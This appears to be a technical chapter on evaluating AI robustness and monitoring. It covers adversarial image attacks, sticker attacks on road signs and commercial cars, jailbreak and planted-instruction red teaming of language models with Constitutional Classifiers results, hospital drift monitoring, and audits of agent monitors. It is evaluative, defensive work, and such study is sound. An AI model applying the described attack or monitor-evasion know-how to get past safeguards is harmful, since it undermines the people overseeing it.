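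RobustBench does not show how accurate an undefended model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for all 186 models in the ranking, the newest from 2024.

| Test and allowed change | Best undefended model | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack | Average accuracy cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
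| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each defended model with an undefended network of the same or a similar design, and averages the differences in accuracy on unaltered images. This is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost by defending a model than the gap to the best undefended model, which may be more accurate because of a better design or more data. About half of the matches are approximate, but those on ImageNet are all exact, so the figure of 8.5 points is the most reliable, although Bunzel took the undefended scores from earlier publications instead of retraining the networks.

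Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% in 2017 to 74% in 2024, but this took a great deal of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that a ten-step search for an attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. They trained models of many sizes, fitted a curve to the results and reached the 74% with 300 million artificial images. According to the curve, accuracy will level off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

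That forecast extends the curve to about a billion times the computation of their best model and assumes no better training method, so the number of years means little. A small study separately supports the 90% ceiling. People also scored about 90% on the altered images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original label. Some of the remaining "errors" on this benchmark are therefore faults in the test.

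### Altered road signs

An attacker who alters a road sign cannot set each pixel in the car's camera. Distance, angle and light keep changing, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers that allowed for these limits and looked like graffiti. On a real stop sign, the stickers made one classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, they worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames.

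The researchers had built both classifiers and had full knowledge of them. The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene, using software called a detector. Another group soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors were outside the scope of their study and that they had since extended the attack to a detector.

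Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks on four commercially sold car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car's software. The researchers did not know how that software worked, so they designed the alterations on two publicly available AI models to see whether they would also fool the cars. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, the attack had no effect. The other two combinations, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed on one research model were tested on another.

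Each combination had only three runs. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph, so each sign stayed in view for longer than it would on a road.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars still remembered it a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from a car that remembers, an attack has to work every time the car might recognise it. If the attack works 85% of the time and the car gets 20 independent looks, the chance that it never recognises the sign is only 4%. Memory helps a fake sign, which needs to fool the car only once. With a 5% chance per look, a fake sign would succeed 64% of the time over 20 looks. Real looks are not independent,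 but the direction of the effect is the same.

However, memory cannot explain the differences between the cars, because the only car without memory resisted every attack on the stop sign and the only car the attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' detectors are a more likely explanation, though four cars are too few to tell.

These tests recorded only whether the car displayed the right sign to its driver. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that researchers should include the tracking, planning and control software in their tests and measure results such as collisions. A planner might stop at a junction because of a map or another car even if the camera misses the sign. The road tests so far show that a cheap alteration can stop a commercially available car from displaying the right sign, and that success against a research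 model does not reliably predict which cars will fail.

### Language models

For images, a researcher can define a set S of allowed changes and search for the worst one. A language model accepts any wording, so nobody can write down a useful S. Developers instead pay people to attack the model, a practice called red teaming, and record how often the attacks succeed.

Misuse and planted instructions are two kinds of attack that need separate tests. In misuse, the user wants harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and looks for a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets around the model's refusals. Planted instructions come from a third party, who puts them in a web page or email that the model reads while working for an innocent user. Testers can measure resistance to planted instructions by how often the model follows them and how often it still finishes the user's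 task. Good results against misuse do not show that a model resists planted instructions, because a filter for weapons chemistry would not stop an instruction to forward someone's emails.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed to protect a language model against misuse. Developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate many examples of both, which the developers vary by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking methods. They then train one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The second can stop an answer partway through.

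The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per successful report. The goal was a *universal* jailbreak, a single approach that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from a model without safeguards.

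None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes the result much less impressive, because a system that refused everything would resist every jailbreak. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute it needed. The researchers tested that version only with automated attacks, and it blocked more than 95% of them.

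Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This calculation holds only if the steps are independent and the attacker cannot try again or find the missing steps elsewhere, so it probably overstates the protection.

The same paper shows how much a success rate depends on which attempts the testers count. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on a sample of the red teamers' own prompts, against a Claude model with ordinary safety training, and 86% of the time on the automated set, against a newer version of that model. The rates differ partly because the researchers had removed from the automated set every prompt that failed against an unrestricted model, whereas an unrestricted model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of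 the red teamers' prompts. The topics and grading also differed, so the gap does not mean that the newer version was six times as vulnerable.

### The later classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could sometimes get past classifiers that judged prompts and answers separately. The team replaced these with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they first screened exchanges with a classifier that used less compute to decide which ones needed a closer look.

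The first check in the final system is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system combined the two scores.

In the table, an attack is "high-risk" if a red teamer used it to get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

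| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Found per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 real queries | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 73 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 38 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 36 | 28 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 50 | 3.5 |

The newer system clearly uses less computation, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, which makes a count this low more likely to occur by chance. The researchers also changed the forbidden questions and the payments partway through the series, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

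Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the two-stage system during the paid programme either, but experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools. This is a reason to be cautious about the final system, which had received fewer attempts.

When the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, their refusal rate was 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, including any correct refusals. That rate is low, but real attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare too, so most refusals could still be mistakes. If one query in 100,000 were such an attempt, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistakes. Mistakes are also more common in some subjects than others. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and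 colleagues found that the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could therefore be refused far more often than once in 2,000 queries.

### Reading an attack success rate

Mądry and colleagues' tests of a single CIFAR-10 network, all with the same limit on changes to the images, show how much the measured error depends on the attacker.

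| Attacker | Network's error |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| Has a copy of the same design with ordinary training | 14.0% |
| Has a separately trained copy with the same adversarial training | 35.8% |
| Has the network itself, takes 7 search steps | 50.0% |
| Has the network itself, takes 20 search steps | 54.2% |

A developer who had tried only the first of these attackers would have concluded that the network was almost immune. The true worst-case error is at least 54.2%, because each successful attack proves that a harmful change exists. An attack success rate is only a lower bound on vulnerability, since an attacker can miss harmful changes that exist. An upper bound requires a proof, such as a certified radius.

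The bound holds only if the attacks counted as successes really succeeded. Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images no longer matched their labels, and these count as successes even though people would disagree with the labels too. Sharma and colleagues found that their best red teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than getting past the classifiers. Counting such attacks can make the reported rate too high.

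For language models, the success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts. A reported rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many attempts the attackers made, how long they worked, and what they knew about the defence. Sharma and colleagues, for example, described their system's design to the red teamers and told them which of their answers had passed, which made this a harder test of the system than an attack by someone without that information.

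Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack defeats a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. Attackers may share methods and build better tools for months after a model is released, so a test result can go out of date even if neither the model nor the data it receives has changed.

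## Tests of monitoring methods

Tests before release can't show how a system will perform after its surroundings change, so the organisation using it has to keep measuring its performance. But the earliest measurements are usually poor evidence of whether its outputs are correct.

| What to monitor | When it can reveal a failure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as X-rays or blood tests | Once enough cases have arrived | Changes in what the inputs mean |
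| The model's outputs | Once enough cases have arrived | Errors that leave the mix of outputs the same |
| Overrides by users | Once users respond to the outputs | Errors that users accept |
| Confirmed results | Days to months later | Rare errors, if doctors confirm few cases |
| Incident reports | After harm or a near miss | Errors that nobody recognises or reports |

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider AI that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. They expect that incident reports would not be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. Hospitals would also lose their usual audits of discrepancies in radiologists' reports, since no radiologist would have read these images.

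Some failures occur before the model produces any output. *State of the AI*, an account of monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, describes a router that uses the information attached to each image to select which algorithms to run. If the router makes a mistake, the right algorithm may never run on the image, and no measure of that algorithm's accuracy would reveal this. The clinic therefore also monitors the software that runs the algorithms and how staff interact with the results.

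### Comparing old and new data

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends treating monitoring as a series of two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. A hospital can apply these tests to patients' data straight away, but it needs confirmed diagnoses to apply them to the model's performance.

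Images contain too many numbers to compare one by one. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several ways around this problem. The most sensitive one used the outputs of the classifier itself:

1. Run the classifier on a reference set of images and on recent images, and record the probability it gives each class. With ten classes, this reduces each image to ten numbers.
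2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative curves, which give the share of images with a probability below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts this gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large if nothing has changed.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. Dividing by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of a false alarm from the whole set at or below 5%.

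Rabanser and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, which they altered by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts the method detected.

| Size of shift | 20 recent images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

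A busy hospital could therefore detect a large shift within a day, but might miss a small one even after 10,000 images. The method also did badly when a shift affected few images. When only 10% had changed, it detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector that checks images one at a time may work better in such cases.

### Thirty false alarms a month

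Suppose a hospital tests 20 features of its patients' data every day, each at the 5% level. Over 30 days it runs 600 tests, so it can expect about 30 false alarms even if nothing changes. If the features are independent, 64% of days will have at least one. If they are correlated, the average number of false alarms is the same, but they fall on fewer days.

With a Bonferroni correction for the 20 daily tests, each test runs at the 0.25% level and the hospital gets about 1.5 false alarms a month. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, it would have to run each test at 0.05/600, or about 0.008%. At that level, a typical comparison of averages would need nearly three times as many cases as at the 5% level to have the same chance of detecting the same change.

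### Control charts

Testing each day separately is also inefficient when a system gets worse slowly, because no single day may be bad enough to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across cases. It keeps a running score, S, and updates it after each patient:

new S = max(0, old S + w).

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model has started to report a finding too often. Let p be the expected probability that the model reports the finding for this patient, given facts such as age and sex. Let R be the increase in the odds that the hospital wants to detect. Then

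w = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the model reports the finding, and
w = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if it does not.

With p = 10% and R = 2, each reported finding adds 0.60 to the score and each patient without one subtracts 0.095. While the model reports the finding in 10% of patients, the score falls by an average of 0.026 per patient, but the zero in the formula stops it from going negative. If the odds double, the model reports the finding in 18% of patients and the score rises by an average of 0.031 per patient until it crosses an alarm limit. A lower limit gives faster alarms but more false ones. Because p depends on the patient, a month with many elderly patients need not raise an alarm.

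### The FAMOS simulation

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring service designed for several hospitals to share. Each site processes its own images and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. The researchers ran 898 past chest X-rays at one British hospital trust and 564 at another through two commercial AI products. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

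The service looked for unusual images one at a time. It reduced each X-ray to 27 numbers and measured how far these lay from the average, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. At the first site it flagged 78 of the 898 images, and the researchers report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. However, they had derived the threshold from the most unusual tenth of the same images, so the service would have flagged nearly 10% of them even if all were good. They also do not report how many of the other 820 images had similar problems, so we can't tell how many the service missed.

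CUSUM charts then tracked how often each product reported each finding, with limits set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Four findings raised alarms. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm in each direction, so 40 findings would produce about four alarms even without drift. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. They also had no confirmed diagnoses to check whether the alarms were real.

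Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results for 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed steady at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The readers there may have started to trust the AI too much, or they may have correctly learned that it was reliable. A falling override rate can't distinguish between these explanations without the true diagnoses.

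The service kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data after that. They lost its image and output results, so they could report those two monitors only for the first site.

The study shows that hospitals can run such a service, but it included no known failure, so it provides little evidence that the service would detect one. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

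### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital would rather know a model's current accuracy than whether its data have changed. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence: if it is 85% confident on average, assume it is right 85% of the time. But models are often overconfident on shifted data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method that requires only that more confident answers are more often right:

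1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases from the original data. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled cases that exceed the same level. If it is 78%, estimate the accuracy at 78%.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The researchers first adjusted each model's confidence to fit the original data.

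| Shift | Average confidence | Garg and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs from other sources | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The new method is clearly better, but its errors were largest for subtypes that were absent from the training data, where a warning would be most useful. With an average error of 11 points, it could miss a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

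Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. The hospital test that raised alarms for 13.5% of patients on the ward and 5.85% in screening shows why. If the hospital knows only these rates and how the test performed on the ward, it cannot tell whether label shift or covariate shift caused the drop in alarms, because the unlabelled results are identical in both cases. Under label shift, 1% of the screened patients are ill and the test is wrong for 5.05% of those screened. Under covariate shift, where each test result implies the same chance of illness as before, 5% are ill and the test is wrong for 3.0%. To estimate the error rate, the hospital must therefore know which kind of shift occurred or confirm some diagnoses.

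### Auditing a random sample

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI labeled normal. Audits like this measure errors directly, but they can require a large number of cases.

Suppose a model's sensitivity used to be 90%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the number of ill patients it needs is

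n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 69.

If 1% of patients are ill, the hospital has to establish the diagnoses of about 6,900 patients to find 69 ill ones. At 100 patients a day, this takes ten weeks. Detecting a fall to 85% requires about 252 ill patients, or 25,200 patients overall. The calculation assumes a single test, so a hospital that repeats the audit every month needs more cases to avoid false alarms.

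Reading only the X-rays that the AI called normal doesn't reduce the work of the audit. If the model's specificity is 95%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the share of missed cases among these X-rays from about 1 in 940 to 1 in 470. By the same formula, radiologists would have to read about 7,600 of them to detect this fall, but only about 1,000 to detect a fall to 50%. In a screening programme, a modest audit can therefore protect patients against a serious failure but not against a gradual decline.

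The audited sample also has to change as the patient population changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) warn about audits with fixed quotas. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and each audit covers 90 men and 10 women. The audits will keep showing an error rate of about 9%, even if the hospital's patients shift from mostly men to 90% women and the true rate rises to about 19%. Kore and colleagues add that software for extracting diagnoses from doctors' reports may also become less accurate as patients change, which can hide a decline in the model's accuracy.

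### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A detector can find a real change in the data that does no harm. In one experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, a classifier trained on photographs of objects from one range of angles was then given photographs of the same objects from other angles. The tests detected the change, but accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes slant differently in the two sets, and this difference did no harm either.

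Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested monitors on a change designed to be harmless. Their two chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into 1,024 numbers, from which the last layer calculates the outputs. The researchers altered these numbers only in ways that did not change the outputs. A monitor of the numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

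The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised alarms for 97% of these changes and the output monitor for 52%. They then tested which signals predicted harm, measured first by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score, while the internal signals did no better than guessing the average harm every time. But one of the internal signals best predicted a loss of AUC, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of harm matters. On these X-rays, both classifiers fell short of the minimum performance the researchers had set in advance, so the results may not hold for a good clinical model.

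The COVID-19 pandemic provided a more natural test. Kore and colleagues studied a model that detects 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images from a hospital system in Ontario. The model's average AUC barely changed during the first wave, but a two-sample test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so this detection is weaker evidence than it appears.

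A stable average does not show that patients were safe, either. COVID-19 was not one of the model's 14 findings, so the AUC could not measure whether the model missed it. An average can also stay stable while scores for individual findings move in opposite directions. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

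The number of images mattered a great deal. When the researchers added extra men to the recent sample, a test with 4,000 images detected the change once the extra men made up 40% of the sample, but a test with 500 images never detected it. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The tests were also much more sensitive to some groups than others. They detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 at 5%, but detected extra patients over 65 only at 30%.

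In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, the monitor detected no shift. It did detect changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Those alarms coincided with worse model performance for some groups. For patients with respiratory disease, for example, the AUC fell by 0.12.

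A harmful change can also leave the inputs looking the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed and would greatly overestimate the risk after vaccination. If the model's inputs don't include vaccination and the patients otherwise look like earlier ones, its outputs stay the same too, so no test on unlabelled data can detect this concept shift.

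An alarm therefore justifies confirming some diagnoses before deciding whether to retrain or switch off the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then labelling the images it most confidently classifies as new. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate of the model's accuracy with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method only helps after an alarm, so a hospital also needs regular audits to catch failures that leave the data looking normal.

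### When an alert changes the outcome

Even confirmed outcomes can give a wrong measure of a model's accuracy if doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent shock in half of the 60. The other 30 go into shock, so the alerts appear to be right 30% of the time when the true figure is 60%.

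Now suppose the model deteriorates, and only 40 of every 100 flagged patients would go into shock without treatment. The doctors no longer trust the alerts and stop acting on them, so all 40 go into shock. In the hospital's records, the share of correct alerts rises from 30% to 40%, but the true share has fallen from 60% to 40%.

One remedy is to monitor only patients who did not receive the extra treatment. Most of these patients have low predicted risk, so their overall error rate is misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the hospital can instead check the model's calibration at each level of predicted risk. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how ill those patients would become without the extra treatment. It also works if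 any bias from that choice stays constant over time. A hospital can't confirm either condition from its records alone.

In the simulations, the method took much longer to detect a problem when doctors treated almost everyone above 50% predicted risk and the change mainly affected high-risk patients. Hardly any of those patients went untreated, so the monitor had little evidence about them.

The researchers also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after an operation, using past records from a registry of 2,434 surgical patients. The chart's score started to rise in May 2020, but it didn't raise an alarm until late that year, about half a year after the apparent change, even with a limit that allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

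A hospital could also assign treatment partly at random, where this is ethical, so that some high-risk patients go untreated. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated this for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, with a follow-up appointment as the treatment. Randomisation sped up the detection of changes in outcomes among patients with an appointment, but slowed it among patients without one, because there were fewer of them.

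A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment gave inconsistent results. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when a change affected every patient, because treatment had made the alerts look less accurate before anything went wrong, but it was among the slowest in other settings. The most sensitive of the methods that allowed for treatment checked whether the model was overconfident in any group of patients. Its alarms are harder to interpret because they can come from one small group or from poor calibration that was there from the start.

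### Language models and agents

The methods above work best when a system has a fixed set of outputs and each case has a correct answer. Language models and agents often meet neither condition, but the arithmetic of audits still applies. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

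An automated monitor can narrow the search. If it flags 1% of tasks and catches 80% of the harmful ones, then 0.8% of the flagged tasks are harmful, and the reviewer needs to read only about 375 flagged tasks. Cunningham and colleagues' probe saves effort in a similar way.

Reading flagged records can't reveal what the monitor misses, however. In this example, only about one in 50,000 unflagged tasks is harmful, so the reviewer would have to read about 150,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting harmful tasks and counting how many the monitor flags takes much less work, but this measures its performance only on the kinds of harm that the developers thought to plant.

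## Tests of corrective actions

An organisation that has confirmed a failure often has to act before it fully understands the cause. The table lists its options, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Action | Failure it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Serious harm with an unknown cause | Everyone loses the system's benefits |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Failure limited to conditions that are easy to recognise | People in the excluded conditions lose the benefits |
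| Hand uncertain cases to a person | Errors concentrated where the model is unsure | Staff time |
| Return to an earlier version | Faulty update | Loss of whatever the update improved |
| Change a threshold | Good ranking of cases, but too many false alarms or missed cases | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
| Recalibrate | Good ranking, wrong probabilities | Some recent confirmed outcomes |
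| Retrain | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Many confirmed outcomes and a full set of new tests |
| Redesign | Missing inputs or the wrong target | Months of work and often a new approval |

### Stopping and restricting

Operators can stop a failing system without knowing why it fails, but stopping is only safe if something else can take over. A hospital that has relied on AI to read its X-rays may no longer have enough radiologists, and a self-driving car that stops in a freeway lane is a hazard. Operators should therefore compare the failing system with its replacement. For example, a sepsis model whose sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 70% may still find patients whom nurses would miss.

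A hospital can also stop using a system for only some patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this and illustrates them with an invented sepsis model. Three months after release, the model's predicted probabilities become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The software automatically switches off alerts for that group, and doctors go back to standard care. Engineers find that a change in workflow has altered when the inputs arrive. They recalibrate the model, test it for seven days without showing anyone its outputs, and restore the alerts.

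The example shows how such a rule would work, but is not evidence that it protects patients. Older patients may also be the ones who most need the alerts. Restrictions work best when they depend on something easy to check, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner. A rule that excludes "unusual images" depends on a detector, which can also fail.

### Handing cases to a person

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Raising the threshold usually lowers the model's error rate on the cases it answers, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. For example, if a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases, mostly where its confidence is low, passing the low-confidence cases to a person would prevent most of those model errors but leave the model handling fewer cases.

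| Cases the model handles | Its errors | Its error rate | Cases for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 100 |
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 400 |

The first 100 referrals remove 30 of the model's errors, but going from 200 referrals to 400 removes only 10 more. Patients benefit only if staff make fewer errors on the referred cases than the model would. The model would get 44 of the 200 cases with the lowest confidence wrong, or 22%. If staff get 10% of them wrong, total errors fall from 60 to 36. If these cases are hard for people too and staff get 25% wrong, the total rises to 66.

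Selective prediction fails when the model is confidently wrong. A classifier that relies on grass to detect cows may label an empty meadow "cow" with high confidence. Even when confidence does fall, the number of cases referred to staff can jump. If a new scanner raises the share of uncertain cases from 20% to 40%, staff immediately have twice as many to review. Yousef and colleagues therefore want pathology laboratories to decide in advance when a model should abstain and when a case should go to a person, and to validate the uncertainty estimates. The person also needs enough time to respond. A radiologist can often read a referred image the next day, but a driver who has to take over on a freeway may have only seconds.

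### Earlier versions and new thresholds

Restoring an earlier version is quick only if the developer has kept it. Fosset and colleagues recommend archiving every version with its settings, release notes and a snapshot of its training data. The old version must also work with today's inputs. If a laboratory has since changed the units of a blood test, the old version may misread every result. Restoring the old version also brings back any faults that the update had fixed.

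Changing a threshold is just as quick, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. In the screening programme described earlier, only 15% of alarms were correct. Suppose a higher threshold raises specificity from 95% to 99% and lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70%. If 100 of 10,000 people are ill, false alarms fall from 495 to 99 and 41% of alarms are now correct, but the test misses 30 ill people instead of 10.

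### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities that a model reports and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, but only 10% of them have the event. The simplest correction uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

- Predicted: ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386
- Observed: ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.197
- Correction: −2.197 − (−1.386) = −0.811

The hospital adds −0.811 to every patient's log-odds and converts the results back to probabilities. This multiplies each patient's odds by 0.444.

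| Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% |

Log-odds always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1, but multiplying probabilities directly can give a result above 1. If the model had predicted a 10% risk for patients of whom 20% had the event, doubling every prediction would raise a predicted risk of 80% to 160%.

The correction adds the same number to every patient's log-odds. A higher log-odds always means a higher probability, so the ranking of patients stays the same. AUC depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't change either. Recalibration therefore can't restore a model's lost ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones.

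The figure of −0.811 is exact only if every patient in the group had a prediction of 20%. If half had 5% and half had 35%, the average would still be 20%, but bringing it down to 10% would take a correction of about −0.90. Software finds the right value by fitting a single number, the intercept. If the model's predictions are also too extreme or too cautious, developers can fit a slope, b, as well:

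new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A slope between 0 and 1 makes the predictions less extreme and still preserves the ranking.

Intercept recalibration suits label shift particularly well. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* applied it to a model that predicts coronary aneurysms (bulges in the heart's arteries) in children with Kawasaki disease. These aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. If only prevalence differed between the cities, the correction would be the difference between the two log-odds, 1.47, which changes the odds by a factor of 4.4.

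Even a simple correction needs enough outcomes. If 10 of 100 patients have the event, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, so a model that predicts 15% might need no correction.

Recalibration can also change decisions. If an alarm sounds at 20%, after the correction of −0.811 it sounds only for patients whose original prediction was at least 36%. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, observed a possible case of this in a study of 1.7 million operations on US veterans. The share of patients who returned to hospital within 30 days fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Six recalibrations restored the accuracy and calibration of a model that predicted these returns, but its sensitivity ended up below its original level. Lowering the predictions without changing the threshold would explain this.

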